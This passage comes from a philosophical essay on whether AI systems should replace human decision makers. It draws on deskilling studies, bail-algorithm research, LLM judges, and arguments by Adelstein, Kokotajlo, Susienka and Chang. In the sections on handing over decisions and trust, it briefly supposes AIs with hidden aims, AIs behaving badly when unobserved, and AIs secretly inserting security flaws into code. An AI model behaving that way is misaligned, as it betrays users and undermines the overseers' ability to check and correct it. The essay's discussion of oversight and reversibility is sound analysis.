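The best evidence of deskilling concerns technical judgement. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without the system, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before its introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The doctors were experienced, and the change took only a few months. But the study was not randomised, so differences between the two groups of patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall.

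A study of pilots suggests that some skills fade faster than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. Most could still control the aircraft well by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. If this holds more widely, people who supervise machines may keep their physical skills but lose the judgement they need when something goes wrong.

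Neither study measured moral judgement, so applying their findings to it could overstate or understate the risk of decline. People practise moral judgement at home and with friends, while a doctor can practise finding adenomas only at work. But a laboratory can tell the doctor whether she was right, whereas an official who wrongly closes a building may never find out. Moral skill is therefore probably harder to learn, and its decline would be harder to notice.

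People can defer to advice without realising it. Krügel and colleagues (2023) gave 767 Americans a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five, along with advice from ChatGPT for or against the sacrifice. Participants' judgements shifted towards the advice, even when they knew that it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have judged the same way without the advice. The experiment found influence on a single occasion, which doesn't show that anyone's judgement got worse.

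We also know a little about how often people take such questions to chatbots. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. That was roughly 340 million of the 18 billion or so messages users sent each week, though many of those wouldn't have asked for a moral verdict. Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorted value judgements in about one in 2,100 conversations with Claude. This could happen when a user asked Claude whether a partner had behaved badly and simply accepted the answer.

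These figures are counts of messages and conversations, so they don't show whether people think less for themselves as a result. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel may also think it over herself and talk to her sister. To measure a decline, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and test them on new moral problems without the chatbot.

### Advisers that answer and advisers that ask

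How much people keep using their own moral judgement may depend on the kind of help they get. Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu have proposed an "artificial moral advisor" that asks for your moral principles and tells you which act fits them best. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers prefer a Socratic assistant, which would question your reasons, point out contradictions and supply missing facts, but leave you to reach the answer.

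Suppose an inspector must decide whether to close an occupied building with walls that may be unsafe. One adviser tells her to close it because she has said she puts safety above comfort. Another asks where the families will sleep, and whether she would decide differently if the building were in a richer district. The second adviser's questions may well lead her to the same decision, but she will be better able to explain it and to recognise cases where she should decide differently.

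Cosmos Institute's *The Model and the Tree* makes a similar distinction between help that extends a person's deliberation, as a map does, and help that replaces it. The essay holds that living well is something people do, so no outside system can do it for them. An adviser can still state a view. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that we can gain moral understanding from what others tell us if we work through the matter together. A friend who says "close it", explains why and listens to objections may teach the inspector more than a machine that only asks questions. Questions can also push people towards an answer while letting them believe they thought of it themselves.

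Advisers that make people do some of the work have done better in tests in other subjects. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students help with mathematics. Some used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and others used a GPT-4 tutor that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers. During practice, the chatbot raised students' grades by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. In an exam without AI, the chatbot group did 17% worse than students who had never had AI help, while the tutor group did about as well as those students.

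Danry and colleagues (2023) came closer to moral questions by asking 204 people to judge whether the reasoning behind socially divisive statements was logically valid. People did better when an AI turned its explanation into a question than when it told them what was wrong with the reasoning. The AI was helping them at the time, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement would last without it. The experiment also tested logic, which isn't enough for good moral judgement because someone can reason validly from cruel premises.

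People may not choose the kind of help that keeps them thinking. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several ways of making people consider a problem before relying on an AI's recommendation, such as having them decide first. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations with these designs than with explanations, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this most. If a department let its inspectors choose their own software, they would probably choose a program that just gives them answers.

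## Whether human decision makers should be replaced

If inspectors end up copying answers from a program, a city may ask why it still pays them. According to premise 5, it should keep them however good the program is, because no improvement in outcomes makes up for what people lose when they stop deciding. To test this, we need to estimate how large the improvement would be, and the best evidence comes from courts.

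### What the bail studies measured

In an American bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge mainly has to predict whether the defendant would miss a court date or commit another crime, so researchers can check whether an algorithm predicts better. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) trained an algorithm on past cases and simulated the results if it had made the decisions. Crime would have fallen by up to 24.7% if the algorithm had jailed as many people as the judges did. Alternatively, it could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. It could have achieved these gains while reducing racial disparities.

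The algorithm would have released some people whom the judges jailed, and nobody knows what those people would have done. We can't assume that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, because a judge may have jailed a man for something the records left out, such as a gang tattoo. Courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so Kleinberg and colleagues could use lenient judges' decisions to see how people behave when released if stricter judges would have jailed them. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried different assumptions.

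*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, reports that the judges in the bail study released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk people facing minor charges. Stricter judges jailed additional people from every risk level instead of choosing those with the next-highest risk. A model trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it didn't copy their inconsistency. Mullainathan, who worked on the study, describes judges treating similar cases differently from one day to the next.

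Later work is less favourable to algorithms. Ashesh Rambachan (2024) used the same data but assumed less about what the judges wanted to achieve, and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes. Results improved when an algorithm took over the decisions in which judges made such mistakes. Whether replacing every human decision was better depended on how much one minds jailing people compared with letting some of them offend.

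*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports that, in the first randomised trial in real courts, judges' decisions about cash bail were no more accurate in cases where they saw an algorithm's recommendation than in cases where they did not. Replacing the judges with the algorithm's risk score, or with a large language model, would have made the decisions worse. The score was too harsh and would have led to cash bail for people who would have behaved well without it. It was also much simpler than the algorithm in the 2018 study, since it only added up points for nine factors. The figure of 24.7% is therefore an estimate of what a good algorithm might achieve, and the one a city buys may perform very differently.

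These studies also define "better" narrowly. In the 2018 study, crime mostly meant failing to appear in court, although violent crime also fell in the simulations. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) points out that people make a moral choice when they decide what an algorithm should predict and how to measure its accuracy. Researchers who count a missed court date and an assault as one failure each are treating them as equally serious, which many victims would dispute.

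### When judges overrule the algorithm

Letting people overrule a system when they think they know better can make decisions worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; later published in the *Review of Economic Studies*) compared judges in a large American city with an algorithm at the same release rate, so that lenient judges would not look worse just for releasing more people. When judges overruled the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have. On average, misconduct before trial rose by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by overruling it at random.

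The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues and similar politics, but far fewer had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, none of which were available to the algorithm. The less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a violent crime while awaiting trial.

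The study included only 62 judges, so the successful group was about six people. Even so, it suggests that a simple choice between people and machines overlooks differences between judges. A court could let the six overrule the algorithm freely and ask the others to get a second opinion first. It would be hard to break this to the others, though, and new judges would have no record to go by.

Pairing a person with a machine often fails to combine their strengths. Hemmer and colleagues (2021) found 53 studies that measured the performance of people alone, an algorithm alone, and people with an algorithm's help. The people with help did best in only 16. Crootof and Kaminski (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, warn of the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to supply an ability the machine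 lacks, assuming that the strengths of the two will add up. But the machine changes the person's job, and she may no longer use the ability she was added to supply.

Judges also have their own reasons for following an algorithm's recommendations. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. One explanation is that judges can point to the recommendation if someone they release commits a crime. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behaviour soon after the vote, and defendants' misconduct rates had barely changed. Premise 5 would therefore protect human judgement that judges partly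 use to protect themselves.

### Language models as judges and jurors

Bail algorithms only estimate a risk, whereas a language model can read the arguments and write a judgment. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The versions of the appeal varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and how well the lower court's decision fit precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, while the judges did the opposite.

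A newspaper column quoted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* suggests that such results show either the judges' fallibility or their wisdom. Which one they show depends partly on the law. A judge who ignores a fixed deadline out of pity has made a mistake, but a judge who considers the person's circumstances under a law that sets a standard of what is "reasonable" may be doing what that law requires. Posner and Saran make a similar point about a later experiment, in which they counted every departure from the law as an error.

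Models agree with each other more than people do, but that doesn't make them more accurate. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) compared how people and models interpreted the ordinary meaning of words. The answers of three leading models from 2025 were on average 20 to 24 percentage points away from the average human answer, while a typical person was 21 to 23 points away. The models therefore represented public opinion no better than a typical person did. But they would give much the same answer in every court, so a litigant who received a wrong answer could not hope for a different one from another judge.

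A model's verdicts can also depend on the politics its user assigns it. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors in controversial criminal cases and collected 432,000 decisions. Emotional statements by defendants could backfire, as they can with human jurors, and the ideology assigned to a juror strongly affected the severity of the verdict. Replacing a jury with a model wouldn't remove ideology from the verdict if someone had to write the juror's profile.

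### Adelstein's case for handing over

The evidence so far concerns narrow decisions and mostly older systems. Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. He thinks human virtue is limited because evolution did not optimise for it, but he sees no comparable limit for AIs, since developers can try to make them honest and compassionate. He also expects AIs to be far more intelligent than people, and able to act in time when new technology creates dangers faster than a government can discuss them.

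He doesn't want these AIs simply to apply our present values. Almost every past society did terrible things that most of its members accepted, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first exception. The AIs should therefore be able to revise their moral views when they find good arguments. Before handing over most critical decisions, Adelstein would require six things:

- **Alignment.** We have strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims, for example because they behave well when they could get away with behaving badly.
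- **Philosophical aptitude.** They want to find out what is right, and sometimes reach moral views that people don't hold.
- **No lock-in.** They remain willing to change their values.
- **Coherence.** Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- **Intelligence.** They are capable enough for the decisions we give them, and vastly more capable than us before we give them most decisions.
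- **Testing.** They have already done well at less important tasks, such as running a company.

Adelstein says current AIs fail the test of coherence, so the argument does not support handing decisions over to them now. It does count against keeping a human veto forever, which he compares to letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

We know that Carlsen is better than a beginner because he wins, and we can score a bail algorithm by whether defendants come to court, but nobody agrees on how to score moral judgement. Adelstein suggests asking professional philosophers whether an AI is better at philosophy than the best humans. That might work while they can follow its reasoning, but if it reached a conclusion that they all rejected, we couldn't tell from a survey whether it had made a discovery or a mistake. He is right that people's disagreement with a system doesn't prove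 it wrong, but this leaves us unsure when his second condition has been met.

He has several answers to the objection that a handover would disenfranchise people. We already let representatives decide for us and don't let children vote, so perhaps democratic participation matters only because it leads to better decisions. People could also keep control of the solar system while AIs decided about the rest of space. Finally, he argues that most future minds will probably be digital. If they are conscious, excluding them from politics would disenfranchise far more beings than a handover would, so he proposes giving them political rights and letting them become the majority.

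Under this last answer, giving votes to conscious digital citizens would be closer to extending the franchise than to delegating a decision, because they would vote in their own interests and not on our behalf. It would also create a new problem, because a company could manufacture millions of voters who shared its views. Adelstein would regulate who may build powerful AIs, and would perhaps require systems from rival companies to agree before they act. Their agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks if the systems tend to give the same answers anyway, as they do with legal interpretation.

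To argue against premise 5, however, he only needs to claim that a large enough improvement would outweigh the value of taking part in decisions, even if taking part is valuable for its own sake. I find this hard to deny.

### Handing over decisions and handing over trust

In March 2026, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo distinguished between handing over *decisions* to AIs and handing over *trust*. People hand over decisions when AIs choose what happens, even if a person still formally approves each choice. They hand over trust when AIs could do them serious harm if the AIs chose to. A programmer who makes every design decision herself but lets an AI write the code has still handed over some trust, because the AI could hide a security flaw in it.

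A city can let a system decide whether each building passes inspection without trusting it much. If engineers recheck a random sample and the city can cancel any pass, the system can't do much damage before somebody notices. A government that let AIs run its army, courts and power stations would be handing over many decisions and also trusting the AIs a great deal. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect powerful people to trust AIs too early, while it is still dangerous, and to hand over decisions too late, long after human approval has become a formality that slows things down.

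Either kind of handover might be temporary. AIs that took charge in an emergency could give decisions back when it was over, and Adelstein would want an early handover to include a legal way for people to retake control, like a constitutional convention. On a podcast, he and his host at Forethought discussed whether people should instead bind themselves to the handover, or "tie ourselves to the mast". A reversible arrangement lets people correct the AIs' mistakes but also lets them undo good decisions that are unpopular. While we can't check an AI's moral judgement, being able to correct its mistakes seems much more important. For the same reason, a city should keep some inspectors in practice even if the system is better, since someone has to be able to take the work back.

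### A person who bears the weight

So far we have looked for the value of human decisions mainly in the life of the person who makes them. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) focuses on what that person owes to others. When a judge sends someone to prison for life, or a doctor decides who gets a treatment, she thinks the person affected is owed a decision by someone who understands what it means for that person's life and takes responsibility for it. Susienka calls this "bearing the moral weight". She bases this duty on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which we owe to people simply because they are people.

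Susienka thinks the defendant loses something even if an AI reaches the same decision as a good judge. The machine can't recognise him as an equal, and a clerk who reads out its verdict doesn't take responsibility for it. She thinks the people who hand over such decisions also lose something. A judge who has to face the person she is sentencing may start to ask whether the law is too harsh. Citizens who leave these matters to machines may stop seeing their society as their own responsibility.

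This improves on the argument from temptation, because the residents or the defendant now benefit from having a human decision maker. But many human judges don't provide much of the recognition Susienka describes, because they consider only a few facts. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) discusses a study by Dhami and Ayton, which found that simple decision trees with a few cues could accurately model British bail decisions. For about three-quarters of the participants, the best model was a rule that used only two factors.

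Susienka could reply that judges ought to do better and that a machine can't even try. It is harder to say how much harm a defendant should bear for the sake of recognition. If a judge would wrongly jail a man for six months and an algorithm would release him, it would be odd to tell him that the judge's mistake respected his dignity more. Susienka accepts that people who have suffered biased treatment might prefer an AI judge, and that we shouldn't necessarily stop them. If so, the defendant seems able to waive the right to a human decision. We still couldn't let him choose whichever judge, human or AI, was more likely to free him by mistake, because other people would bear the risk.

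*AI on the path to good decisions* (2026) argues that most objections to AI decisions assume human superiority and ignore evidence about decision quality. This does not answer Susienka's main argument, which assumes that the AI decides correctly. The criticism applies better to her complaint that an AI treats people as statistics. She writes that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability, but a judge who trusts a defendant because he has a job and a family is also relying on how such people usually behave.

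A human could also take responsibility for a decision that a machine proposed. Susienka requires someone to endorse the judgement for the particular person it affects, which a doctor could do by studying a recommendation, agreeing with it and explaining it to her patient. Susienka doubts this would work in practice, because people under pressure will rarely overrule the machine. The evidence from courts is more encouraging. Judges in the bail trial departed from the recommendation about 30% of the time, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges in general rely too much on such tools. But most judges are not very good at knowing when to depart from a recommendation.

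Pope Leo XIV has defended human control of AI in more general terms. The best objection is that human oversight can make decisions worse, as it did when most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study overruled the algorithm. But people can oversee a system without approving each case. They can set its objective, check samples of its work and switch it off. This keeps someone responsible for the system, although it doesn't give defendants the individual attention that Susienka thinks they are owed.

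### Choices with no best option

All these arguments assume there is a better decision for the machine to find. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that often there isn't. In *Human in the Loop!*, she calls the options in a hard choice "on a par", meaning that we can compare them, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, explains the reasoning with a choice between working as an accountant and as a musician. Suppose neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, any small improvement to one, such as an extra $500 a year for the accountant, would make that career the right choice. For most people who face this choice, it wouldn't. The careers must therefore be related in a fourth way, other than better, worse or equal.

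An optimising system that gives every option a single score can't represent this fourth relation, because two numbers are either equal or one is higher. It will rank the careers even if no ranking of them is true. Chang says that we settle hard choices by committing ourselves. Someone who commits herself to music gives herself a new reason to be a musician. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, a 2026 interview, she says that machines can't do this for us, and compares relying on them to letting well-meaning parents plan our lives. The plan may be good, but we don't make ourselves who we are by following it.

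Chang would rather design machines that recognise hard choices and refer them to people than forbid machines from deciding. She thinks that attempts to forbid it would fail. Something close to her proposal seems possible. Suppose, with invented scores, that a career in accountancy gets 8 for security and 3 for artistic pleasure, and one in music gets 3 and 8. If security has 60% of the weight, accountancy wins by 6 to 5, and at 40% music wins by the same margin. A system could try every weight from 40% to 60% and ask the user to choose if the winner changes. It would still ask if accountancy's security score rose by 0.1, just as an extra $500 doesn't settle a hard choice for a person. Chang would say that this method captures only uncertainty about the weights, but it would return to people many of the decisions they should make.

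A sceptic can reply that the $500 example shows only that we don't know which career is better. If I lift two suitcases and can't tell which is heavier, adding a sock to one won't help, although one may well be heavier. Chang can answer that some choices stay hard even when we know everything relevant about both options. I think she is right about careers, because it is difficult to say what further fact would settle the choice.

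The argument is less convincing when the choice affects other people. In the New Statesman (2021), Chang says that government policies can be on a par too. A woman who commits herself to music shapes her own life. But if an official has to choose which of two families gets a flat, and their claims are on a par, it isn't clear why the official's commitments should decide it. Chang thinks that the difficulty of a choice never by itself permits us to flip a coin. But the families might reasonably prefer a coin flip, because it would give them equal chances.

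### What a refusal would have to be worth

A moderate defender of human inspectors would put a finite value on what we lose when a city replaces them, and we can calculate how large that value would have to be to justify keeping them. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a city carries out 10,000 inspections. Human inspectors wrongly pass 300 unsafe buildings, and a system would wrongly pass 100. Developers offer 400 bribes, of which the inspectors refuse 300 and accept 100. The accepted bribes account for 100 of the 300 wrong passes. Replacing the inspectors would therefore prevent 200 unsafe approvals and end 300 refusals. If *U* is the harm of an unsafe approval and *R* is the value of a refusal, the refusals justify keeping the inspectors only if

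300*R* > 200*U*, or *R* > ⅔*U*

A refusal must count for more than two-thirds as much as an unsafe approval. Suppose an unsafe building has a 2% chance of collapsing and a collapse kills nine people. Each unsafe approval then causes 0.18 deaths on average, so the city would be accepting 36 deaths for the sake of 300 refusals, or about one death for every eight refusals.

The answer may change if we count more than the inspectors' unsafe approvals. Accepting a bribe may be bad in itself, apart from the danger to the residents. If each of the 100 acceptances is as bad as an unsafe approval, replacing the inspectors prevents the equivalent of 300 unsafe approvals, and each refusal must be worth more than preventing one unsafe approval to justify keeping them. A later check weakens the case for replacement. If the inspectors stay and an engineer catches half of their errors, 150 unsafe buildings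 get through, only 50 more than with the system.

| Assumption | Harm prevented by replacement, in unsafe approvals | Least a refusal must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 200 | ⅔ |
| Each accepted bribe is as bad as an unsafe approval | 300 | 1 |
| A later check catches half of the inspectors' errors | 50 | ⅙ |
| The same check also catches half of the system's errors | 100 | ⅓ |
| The check covers only inspectors, and accepted bribes count | 150 | ½ |

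Comparing checked inspectors with an unchecked system makes the inspectors look better than they are, because a city that can check people can usually check a system too. Checking the inspectors also removes some of what a defender of human decision makers wants to keep, because fewer of the inspectors' refusals affect the outcome.

A defender may object that inspectors do other things well besides refusing bribes. Under the surviving version of premise 1, every decision they make for the right reasons has value. If they get the other 9,700 decisions right for the right reasons, each needs to be worth only about 2% as much as preventing one unsafe approval. That is much less per decision, but together the decisions must still outweigh 36 deaths.

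Susienka's argument is a reason to look at the same numbers from a resident's point of view. If humans inspect the buildings, someone who moves into a randomly chosen one has a 0.06% chance of being in it when it collapses. If the system inspects them, the chance is 0.02%. A resident who cared about having a human inspector might accept the extra risk of 4 in 10,000, since people take larger risks for lesser reasons. But the residents should make that decision, and the inspector's wish to keep exercising her virtue gives her no right to make it for them.

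### Triage, sentencing, private life and government

Delay in medical triage can kill, and patients gain little from the moral life of whoever decides the order of treatment, so a hospital has a strong case for using a system that has proved better in its own wards. Doctors' discretion has a mixed record. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of patients with an irregular heartbeat in which most departures from the guidelines had no good medical justification. But another study found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because doctors know when the guidelines don't fit. A sensible hospital would let nurses move a patient up the queue when they see something the system can't, and later check whether such changes helped. It should also still have a person explain to families why a patient had to wait.

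Sentencing is different because judges must consider more than the risk of reoffending. Virginia gave judges a tool that identified low-risk offenders, whom they could spare from prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimated that following the tool strictly would have shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment, with slightly more reoffending. It would also have lengthened young offenders' sentences relative to older people's, because young people reoffend more. Judges often overruled the tool to be lenient to the young. That looks like an error if the aim is to prevent crime, but many people think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same act. Mercy does not justify the judges' tendency to depart from the tool in ways that gave black defendants longer sentences.

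We can't do the break-even calculation for sentencing until we agree on what counts as an error, and that is partly what the judge is there to decide. Susienka's argument is also strongest here, because the state is about to take away years of someone's life. I would keep human judges, show them how their sentences compare with their colleagues' and require them to give reasons for unusual ones. If a system could reliably detect the effect of race on sentences, courts should use it to correct judges, even if the judges dislike it.

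Premise 5 comes closest to being true about private life. If a woman chooses music over accountancy and regrets it, she bears most of the consequences herself, and her choice doesn't make anyone else's building unsafe. And Chang thinks no system could make this choice correctly. The woman might let a program choose her insurance, because she can say in advance what would make one policy better than another. But if she let it choose whom to marry, a marriage as happy as the program predicted wouldn't make up for the fact that she hadn't made the choice herself.

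A tax office can measure whether a system detects more fraud without accusing more innocent people, and voters lose very little if the system does that work. They lose much more if a system decides how heavily to tax the rich, because voters disagree about what they owe one another and have no agreed measure for judging the answer. A parliament could use a system to estimate the likely effects of ten tax plans and still vote on the plans itself. It could also make every delegated power expire after a few years unless members vote to renew it, so that members have to look at the results and someone has to defend them.
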